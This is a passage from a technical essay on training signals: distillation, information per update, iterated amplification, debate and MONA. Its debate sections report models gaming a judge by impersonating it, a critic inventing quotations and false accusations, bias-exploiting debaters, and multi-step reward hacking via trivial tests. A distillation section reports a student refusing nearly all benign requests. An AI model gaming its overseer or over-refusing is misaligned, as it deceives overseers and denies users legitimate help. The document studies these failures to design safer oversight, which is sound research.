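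A trainer can also remove the noise from sampling each token by using the teacher's whole distribution to compute the divergence over the entire vocabulary and differentiate it exactly. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the exact and sampled versions in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, using a model with 4 billion parameters. The chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 84.1% with the exact version and 82.1% with sampled tokens on the 2025 AIME, and 60.0% and 57.3% on HMMT, another competition. The exact version needs more memory, and Li and colleagues found that scoring one sampled token per position worked about as well as scoring several of the most likely tokens.

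### Ignoring later tokens

In this loop, each token's advantage covers only the disagreement at that token, so a choice that leads to disagreement later is not penalized for it. This is a simplification, because the choice also affects what text the two models read next, and the exact gradient of the total divergence would therefore count later disagreements too. Thinking Machines Lab says that counting later tokens is more correct mathematically, but found that it did not improve results.

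The shortcut greatly reduces noise. When each token's credit also counts later tokens, the variance can grow with the square of the answer's length. Suppose an answer has 5,000 tokens and the disagreements are independent and similar in size. The credit for the first token contains 5,000 noisy terms, the credit for the second contains 4,999, and so on, for a total of about 12.5 million. With the shortcut, each token's credit contains only one term, for a total of 5,000, so the variance is about 2,500 times smaller.

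Even without noise, the exact gradient can push the student towards the wrong choice. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) studies a student that must choose A over B fifteen times in a row. The teacher picks A with a probability of 0.9999 each time, but if the first choice is B, it picks at random from then on, as the untrained student does. At the first choice, the teacher's log-probability for A is 9.2 higher than for B. After A, the student would disagree with the teacher by about 3.9 at each of the 14 remaining steps, or 55 in total, whereas after B they would agree perfectly. The 55 outweighs the 9.2, so the exact gradient pushes the student towards B. In the experiment, the student put nearly all its probability on B and recovered only after it had matched the teacher at the later steps. A student trained with the shortcut soon succeeded as often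 as the teacher.

The same bias can distort safety training. Strauss and colleagues distilled a model with 8 billion parameters into one with 1.7 billion, using 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. The student that counted later tokens ended up refusing nearly all of them, because a short, formulaic refusal can differ from the teacher's choices in fewer places than a helpful answer can. With the shortcut, the student's refusal rates moved towards the teacher's. On some other tasks, counting later tokens helps, because it steers the student to a method it can already carry out.

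### How much cheaper than reinforcement learning

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains the best-known comparison. Qwen's developers took one model with 8 billion parameters, which had already learned from answers written by teachers, and continued its training in two ways on mathematics and programming questions:

| Further training | AIME 2024 accuracy | At least one correct in 64 attempts | GPU hours |
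|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation reached a higher score with a tenth of the computing time. The developers take the third column as evidence that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, widens the range of problems a model can solve. This evidence is weak because the competition has 30 problems a year and the difference is one problem. The 1,800 hours also exclude the computing time used to train the teacher, and Qwen's teachers had gone through reinforcement learning.

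Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with public tools. Supervised training on 400,000 prompts brought a student with 8 billion parameters to 60% on the same competition, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more supervised training would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute. The lower figure assumes that the teacher's written answers already exist, and the higher one includes the compute needed to generate them. The company did not run this longer supervised training, but estimated that it would need about two million prompts, assuming that the trend from smaller amounts of data continues.

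A second experiment better isolates the effect of signal density. The company trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute. Both runs ended at about the same policy, so the difference is the extra compute needed to find that policy by trial and error instead of copying it from a model that already has it.

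Distillation can be unstable. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), standard on-policy distillation collapsed midway through training on logic puzzles. On AIME, a distillation variant took a small student from 10% to over 41% in 150 updates, while GRPO reached about 25%.

### Counting bits

One explanation for the gap counts information. If an answer passes with probability p, the grade carries on average

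H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This is at most 1 bit, when p is one half. When p is 0.001, it is only about 0.011 bits, because failure is almost certain. The correct answer provides −log₂ p bits, which is about 10 bits when p is 0.001, or roughly 870 times as much.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord extends the comparison to computing time. Predicting text provides at most 16 bits of information per token early in training and perhaps 3 later. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate more than 10,000 tokens on a reasoning problem, or perhaps a million on a long agent task, before it receives one grade. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He guesses that the gains will be narrower as a result,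 with models improving on the tasks developers choose and less on everything else. By the same count, distillation provides information at every token of an answer.

The answer is at least as informative as the grade, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the grade. At a pass rate of 90%, the formulas seem to show the opposite, with 0.47 bits for the grade and 0.15 for the answer, because the first figure is an average over passes and failures, while the second applies only when the model's most likely answer is right. Ord also stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more valuable than others.

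Critics of the argument build on that last point. Reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, which is hard to explain if it supplies so little information. They explain this by arguing that most of the bits in ordinary text are irrelevant to the task. Predicting the next word of a web page teaches a model a little about many things, and what helps it solve equations is hard to separate from the rest. A grade is one bit, but it is entirely about success at the task. A few such bits are enough if pretraining has already brought the model close to the desired behaviour, though they would not be enough for it to learn a language from nothing.

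Results from DeepSeek's R1-Zero support the critics on this. The model was trained for 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, so the correctness grades carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. That was enough to raise its AIME accuracy fivefold. Counting bits correctly predicted that distillation would be faster, but greatly overestimated the gain. By that count, an answer thousands of tokens long should have provided thousands of times as much information as a grade, but the distilled copy in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment learned only seven to ten times faster.

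Overlap between the scores accounts for part of the shortfall. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) trained a student on saved answers to a single question and varied how many tokens of each answer the teacher scored. Scoring up to 7,168 tokens instead of only the first 1,024 added very little accuracy. Training on any one block of 1,024 tokens, even a late one, cut the student's disagreement with the teacher by about 92% in that block and by 46% to 70% in the others, so the student learned largely the same thing from each block. In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a small student reached 38.4% accuracy when trained on a random 80% of the tokens, compared with 30.2% when trained on all of them.

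The critics' case also has weak points. Training a model on its own successful answers, with a loss on every token, looks as dense a signal as pretraining, but the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which answers passed. Zhao and colleagues point out that this procedure is itself a policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It has no more information than reinforcement learning and ignores the failures, so the critics' observation that it tends to do worse than policy gradients is weak evidence about dense signals. Even when the reward bit is relevant, the gradient can still be noisy, because GRPO applies that bit to every token alike.

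Relevance and density are separate properties, and a teacher that is good at the task can give scores that have both. How relevant the scores are depends on which tokens they single out.

### Which tokens the teacher marks down

In an encouraging example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher gives the heaviest penalties to the tokens that begin the misguided phrases. It gives the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer follows from the text before it.

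Systematic studies have found much less precise credit, mostly in self-distillation, where a single model is both student and teacher. The student is given only the question, while the teacher is also given the correct solution or feedback such as an error message, so no stronger model is needed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation matched GRPO on a model with 4 billion parameters while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens. It did slightly worse than GRPO on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which may have been too weak to use the solution.

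*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examines self-distillation on programming tasks, including the token in each failed answer where teacher and student disagree most. In 45% to 71% of cases, the disagreement was over something unrelated to the program's logic, such as a comment. That token was the main cause of the failure in only 1.1% to 8.9% of cases.

Those tokens can still affect what comes next. When the researchers replaced only that token with the teacher's choice and let the student continue, 9.9% of the failed programs came out correct. Letting the teacher write everything from that point on raised this only to 13.3%. A comment can commit the model to a different approach, so a score may help training even when it doesn't mark the error. For an overseer, the scores are a poor guide to where the student went wrong.

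Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, explain what such a teacher measures. Call the question x, the feedback z and the student's answer y. If the model's predictions with and without the feedback are consistent with each other, the token scores add up to

log [P(z given x and y) / P(z given x)]

Each token's score is then how much that token changes the strength of the model's prediction of the feedback. If the feedback is "pass", this is the step-by-step change in the chance of success that value networks try to estimate, but on a logarithmic scale. Filler can also predict the feedback. On one programming problem, stock phrases about solving the task efficiently scored as highly as the choice of algorithm. To correct for this, Shen and colleagues subtract part of the score that the same token would get under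 an unrelated question.

A separate, stronger teacher has a different problem, because it has to score text it would not have written. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, compared the sign of the teacher's score on the final answer with whether that answer was right. The two disagreed 30.6% of the time with a teacher of 4 billion parameters and 50.6% with one of 235 billion. The largest teacher gave negative scores to nearly all answers, including 97.8% of the correct ones. This is a harsh test, because a final answer mostly follows from the reasoning before it, as in the ice-cube example. Stronger evidence comes from their next experiment, which replaced the teacher's scores with a fixed advantage of −0.5 on the fifth of tokens that the student had given the lowest probability. The student improved about as much as it did with the teacher.

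In that experiment, much of the teacher's apparent effect may have been the student learning to avoid tokens to which it already assigned low probability. That cannot fully explain results elsewhere. Li and colleagues took a model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled its earlier version back into it. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained, so it was picking up behavior specific to that teacher. A larger teacher from the same family lowered the student's performance to the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student on benchmarks. A teacher's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help.

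The teacher's scores also become less useful as an answer gets longer. When Li and colleagues cut off student answers after 1,000 tokens and let the teacher finish them, accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than with the student's own endings. When they cut the answers off after 16,000 tokens, the difference was 2 points. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With 10,000 or more, training broke down late in the run, and the breakdown started at the ends of the answers. Dense scores may therefore be least reliable on the long agent tasks where a single grade is also weakest.

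### New knowledge and unlikely tokens

Reverse KL, like a pass-or-fail reward, gives a weak signal when the student rarely picks the correct token. The average push on a token's logit is p(v) × [log q(v)/p(v) + KL], and the factor p(v) makes it small whenever the student hardly ever picks that token. Suppose the ten-option student gives the correct option a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly, with the same teacher as before. The push on the correct option is then 0.009, compared with 0.001 from a pass-or-fail reward and 0.999 from a label. Strauss and colleagues prove that the whole gradient can nearly vanish while student and teacher are far apart, if the log-ratio hardly varies among the tokens the student is likely to choose. This is another case of low reward variance, because the log-ratio is the reward here.

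The forward KL divergence avoids this because it averages over the teacher's choices. Its push is q(v) − p(v), or 0.909 in the example. The researchers compared the two divergences by teaching a student to use programming interfaces that came out after the student's release. With forward KL, or an equal mixture of forward and reverse, the student soon named the right interface as often as the teacher did. It learned much more slowly with reverse KL, even though the software computed the divergence over the full vocabulary and so did not depend on sampling the right token. Reverse KL did as well or better when the student was already fairly competent.

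### What an overseer gains and loses

The main advantage of distillation is that its target is known. A student that behaves exactly like the teacher has a divergence of zero, and an overseer can test the teacher before training starts. When a policy trains against a reward model, nobody knows beforehand which outputs will score highest. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour that is likely under the teacher. This guarantee is limited because the teacher's predictions depend on the student's text. Given repetitive text, a model tends to predict more repetition, so a student stuck in a loop can match its teacher's predictions perfectly. Strauss and colleagues suggest that this is why versions of distillation that count later tokens have produced repetitive answers.

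An overseer can also use an earlier version of a model to repair a later one. Thinking Machines Lab trained a chat model on a mixture of internal documents and conversations, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model raised that score to 83%, and the score on questions about the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%. The same procedure would presumably restore any other behavior the earlier version had, including bad behavior.

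The overseer gives up an independent check on results. A program that tests an answer can catch a plausible mistake, but a teacher that makes the same mistake will score it favourably. Some methods keep both signals. The test determines whether an answer's tokens become more or less likely, and the teacher determines only how much each token's likelihood changes. A misleading teacher can then misdirect credit within an answer, but it cannot make the tokens of a failed answer more likely.

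Self-distillation can also cause problems for anyone who reads the model's reasoning or relies on its behavior staying stable. According to *DRIFT* (2026), earlier analyses found that teachers with privileged information can gradually suppress the student's expressions of uncertainty, and that performance on hard problems then declines. The teacher has no reason to express uncertainty because it has seen the solution, but the student hasn't, and its expressions of uncertainty are useful to a reader. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reports that answers can become so alike that generating more of them no longer helps. In *Denser ≠ Better*, a self-distilled model forgot more of its earlier skills than one trained with GRPO, and formatting quirks grew as teacher and student reinforced each other.

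The larger limit is the supply of teachers. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) proposes giving the teacher's scores more than their normal weight, and Li and colleagues report that this pushes students past their teachers. But a model still has to find a behaviour before a student can copy it, and in Qwen3 the teachers had found it with the more compute-intensive method. The most capable model at any given time has no stronger single model to score it. Its overseer can go back to grading outcomes, or try to assemble a better teacher from several copies of the model working together.

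## Iterated amplification and debate, where the overseer is built from trained models

Several copies of a model working together, perhaps with a person directing them, may do better than one copy. In iterated amplification, the next version of the model trains on answers or grades from such a team. In debate, two models argue in front of a judge, and each trains to win. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both methods in 2018.

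Debate trains its models with reinforcement learning. Amplification can use supervised learning or reinforcement learning, and in 2018 and 2019 a few safety researchers argued online about which to use. Nobody had the data to settle the argument at the time, but experiments with trained debaters now provide evidence on parts of it.

### A team of copies as the teacher

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a training loop involving a person and a model. The person breaks a question into subquestions, has copies of the model answer them, and combines the results into an answer. The model then learns to predict that answer directly from the question. This makes its copies better assistants, so the person's next answers with their help improve, and the model trains on those. To save the person's time, a second model learns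 to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it takes over that role in producing the training data.

In one of the five test tasks, the model must work out where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 64 times. A question about 64 repetitions splits into two questions about 32, so a team of model copies that can each handle 32 can together handle 64. After training on the team's answers, a single copy can handle 64 as well. Starting from one repetition, the model reaches 64 after six such doublings.

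In these experiments, a short program, rather than a person, split the questions. The models learned all five tasks at most modestly more slowly than they did when trained on correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary supervised training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the researchers chose tasks that divide neatly, so the results do not show whether people can divide real problems this way.

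The model in this loop gets a label for every token and no reward, so the training signal is as dense as in distillation. Christiano and colleagues did not expect this to be enough in general, and suspected that for many important applications they would instead learn a reward function from the team and train the model to maximise it.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much a model can gain by imitating an improved version of itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that gives each move a probability p(a) and predicts the winner with a number v. Before every move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The network guides the simulations and evaluates the positions they reach. Moves that the search explores more often get a higher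 search probability π(a), and these probabilities usually favour stronger moves than the network would choose by itself. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the training loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.

Only the first term, which trains the network to predict the winner, uses the result of the game. The second term trains the policy by supervised learning, with the search probabilities as labels. Its push on a move's logit is the search's probability minus the network's, π(a) − p(a). If the network gives the best move a probability of 0.001 and the search gives it 0.9, the push is 0.899, whereas a reward for picking that move would give an average push of about 0.001.

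The search does most of the credit assignment by comparing moves from the same position, and the policy is trained only to copy the search's output. The results of games still drive the whole method, which Silver and colleagues call reinforcement learning. The search can miss good moves because it explores a move less often when the network gives it a low probability.

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move without search, was rated 3,055. A 200-point gap corresponds to a 75% chance of winning for the stronger player, so at 2,130 points below the full program, the network was much weaker than the search it had learned to imitate. The program still improved because each new search started from a better network. The network alone also came close to the 3,144 rating of AlphaGo Fan, the complete program that had beaten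 the European champion in 2015 and whose policy's training had included policy gradients. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) uses the same training target for other board games.

Iterated amplification replaces the search with a team of copies of the model. Christiano and colleagues note that their method has no external objective. In Go, the result of each game corrects the program's predictions. But for a question about economic policy, what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person combines the subanswers, so the loop cannot correct a bad way of combining them.

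### Two ways to use an overseer's score

William Saunders compared supervised and reinforcement updates for amplification in a forum post, *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019). In both, a team of copies acts as an overseer that gives each answer x a score s(x). For the first update, the trainer samples many candidate answers, keeps the one with the highest score, x*, and raises its probability by following

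∇p(x*)

For the second, the trainer samples one answer from the model and follows

s(x) ∇log p(x)

The second formula is the ordinary score-function gradient. In the ten-option example, once the search has found the correct option, the first formula gives the same push as the second gives on average, because Saunders wrote the gradient of the probability rather than of its logarithm. Supervised training normally uses the logarithm, which would make the push ten times as large in this example.

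Search still takes many samples to find a rare answer. If all candidates come from a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001, a 90% chance of finding it takes about 2,300 samples. The search then discards the failed samples, so a supervised update uses only the success, while the score-function gradient averages it with all the failures.

Saunders argued that with perfect training and unlimited computation, imitation and reinforcement updates would both lead the model to give the answer the overseer scores highest. In practice, Saunders expected imitation to be faster and less surprising when human examples provide a good starting point. Reinforcement could be faster when the examples are poor or hard to reproduce.

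Two commenters, the safety researcher Rohin Shah and the cryptographer Wei Dai, objected that the first update is not really imitation. In imitation, a trainer would ask the overseer questions and train the model on its answers, and a cautious overseer might search very little. Saunders replied that the person being imitated can run a large search, so imitation allows large searches unless the designers find a way to rule them out.

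### The case for reinforcement

Christiano usually had reinforcement learning in mind for the training step, partly because imitating an expert exactly is often harder than doing the expert's task. A model that lacks the capacity to copy the expert exactly will do so approximately, and may lose what mattered. For example, a robot that moves almost like an expert picking up a glass may miss the glass. Rewarding the robot for picking up the glass reinforces any movement that works, even one unlike the expert's.

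Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training, so similarity to an expert's moves was a poor measure of strength. However, AlphaGo Zero's own policy was useful even though it was a very inexact copy of the program's search.

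Shah asked why amplification would need reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually has to assign credit over a long sequence of actions, but here the model gives one answer and immediately receives one score. Christiano replied that the model has to produce the answer one word at a time, so training needs the score-function gradient and a learned baseline. Even if the answer counts as one action, its score has to be shared among all its words.

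Reinforcement makes the overseer's job more demanding, because an overseer who grades answers has to understand what the model knows. Otherwise the model can earn a high score with an answer whose flaws only the model could detect. Christiano called this problem informed oversight and thought that safe versions of the alternatives would have to solve it too, so avoiding reinforcement would bring little benefit.

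Dai worried that training would sooner or later sample an answer that exploits a flaw in the overseer. That answer would score highly, the update would make it more likely, and eventually the model would give it most of the time. Saunders agreed, but thought imitation had the same problem if the overseer being imitated runs a search. For example, if one answer in 1,000 fools the overseer into giving its highest score, a search over 2,300 samples has a 90% chance of finding such an answer, and the supervised update then raises that answer's probability at full strength. Imitation is safer only if the search is small or the overseer answers without one.

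Saunders hoped that an overseer could spend more computation on each answer as the number of samples grows, or reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one, but described both ideas as not yet realized.

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up supervised training. But Hubinger also wanted the overseer to inspect the model's internal workings, and expected transparency to be so hard to achieve that training would need a strong gradient towards it, which a simple pass-or-fail check would not provide. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) develops this into a proposal to train on the overseer's judgement of whether the model is dangerous. Hubinger warns there that a model trained to pass such an inspection may learn to hide what the overseer is looking for.

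Hubinger left open whether approval or imitation is more efficient. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, which suggests that approval provides more information. But imitation could also provide a lot of information if a strong language model computed the distance between the model's answer and the overseer's, and that distance would be easier to differentiate.

### Debate and errors that nobody visits

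Christiano's main argument for debate is that debaters can direct training to the subquestions where the errors are. Suppose each question splits into four, for six levels, and one of the 4,096 answers at the bottom is wrong. If amplification trains on a random question from the bottom level, it has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching the error. A debater who knows about the error, and gains by exposing it, can choose the right branch at each level and lead the judge to it.

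For debate to work, the debater's reward has to depend on the outcome of the whole debate. In amplification by reinforcement, each subanswer gets its own score, as if its subquestion were the original question. In debate, a subanswer earns credit by helping one side win the main argument, so training can teach a debater to steer the debate.

But the debater first has to learn which branches to choose. If it chooses at random, it also finds the error only once in 4,096 attempts, and because the other attempts earn no reward, it has almost no reward variance to learn from. It therefore needs some earlier ability to recognise a suspicious branch. Debate shifts the problem of rare successes from the model that answers to the model that criticises, which helps if recognising flaws is easier than finding correct answers.

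### A generator and a critic trained together

An early training experiment gave modest support to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that debate training raised a judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent, a setup called consultancy, produced no such gain. The debaters argued for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions, so the experiment did not test whether debate teaches a model to find better answers.

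Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this with a much stronger model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. In the debate version, one network played both the generator, which solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic, which responded with a short critique. The judge read the exchange eight times. The generator's reward r was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

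The software also reduces some of the noise in assigning credit between turns. It chooses one turn at random, samples several versions of that turn from the same earlier text, and trains only on those versions. Luck in the earlier turns therefore cannot make one version look better than another.

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
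| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small, and it comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. The behavior after the peak matters more. Without a critic, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic, and the judge's written evaluations eventually shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Accuracy stayed near its peak in the runs with a critic. This stability is valuable on tasks without known answers, because nobody can pick the best moment to stop training on them.

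This is good evidence for Dai's prediction about exploiting the overseer. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that every model they trained directly on the judge's scores learned to exploit the judge. They suspect that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something counteracts it.

Exploits may win partly because they are easier to learn. When Kenton and colleagues used a fifth of the training problems, models trained on correct answers generalised much worse, but generalisation fell much less for models trained on the judge's scores. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, updates towards an exploit would point in the same direction across problems and add up, even when the reward on any one problem is noisy.

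The critic exploited the judge as well. It learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, but also to complain about ambiguous wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting it to short answers without prior reasoning, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations. Instructions to be honest made no difference, because the reward for winning overrode them. When critiques had no length limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing long ones, and accuracy collapsed. A game that one side nearly always wins has little reward variance, so neither side can learn much from it. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, which may leave no room to explain a subtle error.

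Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not require the critic to be honest, because only the generator's first answer is used after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt. This is reasonable as long as the critic's false accusations do not teach the generator bad habits. With the weakened judge, letting the generator reply to the critique made the judge more reliable and the generator more accurate, although the generator also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

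Kenton and colleagues also mention a separate experiment with less positive results. The generator again became more accurate, but exploitation of the judge got worse as the critic learned to make spurious objections. They attribute part of the difference to easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training.

### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied debate in 2026 without updating any model. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model scored the results. Selecting the best-scoring of n solutions imitates the effect of training the generator, and selecting the most damaging critique does the same for the critic.

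This procedure is the search half of Saunders's first update. On the programming questions, choosing the best of up to 20 solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, so exploitation appeared without any reinforcement, as Saunders had predicted in reply to Dai. Adding a critic removed the effect, but selecting stronger critiques made no significant difference to accuracy.

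That last result seems to conflict with the conclusion of Kenton and colleagues that the critic has to train alongside the generator. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. But the two experiments optimize against the critic differently. Thousands of training updates can produce a new tactic that works on every question, while choosing among 20 solutions to one question can't. A fixed critic may therefore be enough for selection but not for training. Arcadia Alignment also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so the critics often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them.

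Both experiments are only a limited test of Christiano's claim about steering. In each, a critic responds to a complete solution and the debate has at most one further reply, so there is no deep tree of subquestions in which an error could remain hidden. Arcadia Alignment's listed next steps include debates that split a problem recursively.

To help, a critic must also be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tests models without debate training. The judge also has to check the critic's claims. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of that work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that some judges only summarised the critique, and debate did not help them.

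### Judges that can be persuaded

Kenton and colleagues used a model as the judge in their experiment because human verdicts would be far too slow for so many updates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges, using debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. The model judges had much less room to improve, and the debaters' advantage over them was smaller.

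Human judges can be misled too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater deliberately exploits a cognitive bias. Among judges who did not base their decision on inconsistencies in the stories, 63% sided with that debater. Only two of the eight judges who did so sided with that debater, but eight people are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects a judge. Training debaters on human verdicts would reward them for learning to exploit such biases.

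### When the overseer is also trained

The ten-option example shows why the kind of mistake an overseer makes matters more than how often it makes one. Suppose that one overseer gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time, while another is reliable except that it always accepts one particular wrong option. With the average reward as the baseline:

| Overseer | Average push on the correct option | Average push on the particular wrong option | Draws until noise equals signal |
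|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | +0.090 | −0.010 | 8 |
| Wrong at random 20% of the time | +0.054 | −0.006 | 52 |
| The same, averaging eight verdicts | +0.054 | −0.006 | 14 |
| Always accepts one wrong option | +0.080 | +0.080 | 8 |

Random mistakes make training slower, and averaging several verdicts recovers much of the lost speed. A consistent mistake adds no noise relative to the signal, so training is as fast as with a perfect overseer, but it reinforces the wrong option as strongly as the correct one would have been. More verdicts from the same overseer would not help, and a smooth training curve is not evidence that the overseer is right.

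This matters for amplification because the model that trains on the overseer's scores becomes part of the next overseer. Random errors mostly average out before they reach the next overseer, but consistent errors persist, and a team of copies is likely to share them. Carro and colleagues found that adding more model judges did not significantly improve accuracy, whether the judges voted or deliberated. With human judges, a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

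Training a judge by reinforcement works well when someone knows the right verdicts. In *J1*, Whitehouse (2026) trained judge models this way on synthetic data, and a 32-billion-parameter version outperformed the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks. Kenton and colleagues found that the signal becomes much weaker when it passes through another model. They rewarded one critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They rewarded a second critic for convincing a fixed judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was either too noisy or too resistant to changing its verdicts. In either case, the reward would vary little between good and poor critiques compared with the noise.

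Hubinger traced what repeated training would lead to if it worked perfectly. Training by imitation leads to an enormous tree of people consulting people. When the reward is approval, the tree alternates between people and models, and each model has learned to win the approval of a person advised by other such models. A guarantee about this second tree would have to cover the behaviour of all its models, including any that had learned to game the approval signal. Hubinger notes that approval training also leads to the tree of people if people score an answer by how close it is to what they would have said before seeing it, but the model then gets no credit for a good answer that nobody on the team would have thought of.

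## MONA, a method that stops credit from flowing between steps

If overseers approve only of answers close to their own, the model loses credit for some good answers, but it also gains nothing from a plan that nobody else understands. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) aims for similar protection on tasks with many steps while losing less of that credit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed and tested it in *MONA*.

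Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with all the rewards that come after it, whether or not anyone knows why the step helped. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its reward for the program is the share of those tests that pass, and its reward for the tests is a tenth of a rater's score. In this invented example, the rater gives thorough tests 0.9 and ten copies of one trivial test 0.8, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The total reward is then 0.09 + 0.60 = 0.69 for the thorough tests and 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08 for the trivial ones, so training reinforces writing trivial tests even though the rater preferred the thorough ones.

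Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. The agent gets the high reward only if it combines at least two steps. An overseer will keep reinforcing this pattern unless they notice it and change the reward.

### The two objectives

Write r(i) for the reward at step i and T for the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to choose the action at step i that maximises the expected value of

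r(i) + γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) r(T)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much credit an action gets for later rewards. With γ = 1, a reward counts fully however late it comes. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% of its value, and one fifty steps later for about 0.5%. Discounting weakens the incentive for a long plan, but a large enough reward at the end can still make the plan worthwhile.

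MONA sets γ to zero, which removes the later rewards completely, and adds a new term:

r_I(i) + r_A(i)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the example, the rater's score serves as the approval. When the model writes the tests, MONA compares only 0.09 with 0.08, so it reinforces the thorough tests.

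In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of foresight, the reward and optimisation. Ordinary training gets most of its foresight from optimisation, which finds whatever sequence of steps earns a high reward. Under MONA, all of it comes from the reward, which the overseer has to set for each step without seeing what that step led to.

With a policy gradient, a trainer can collect whole episodes as usual, split them into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and run the standard update. The update then multiplies each action's log-probability gradient by that step's reward plus approval, instead of by the sum of rewards from that step onward.

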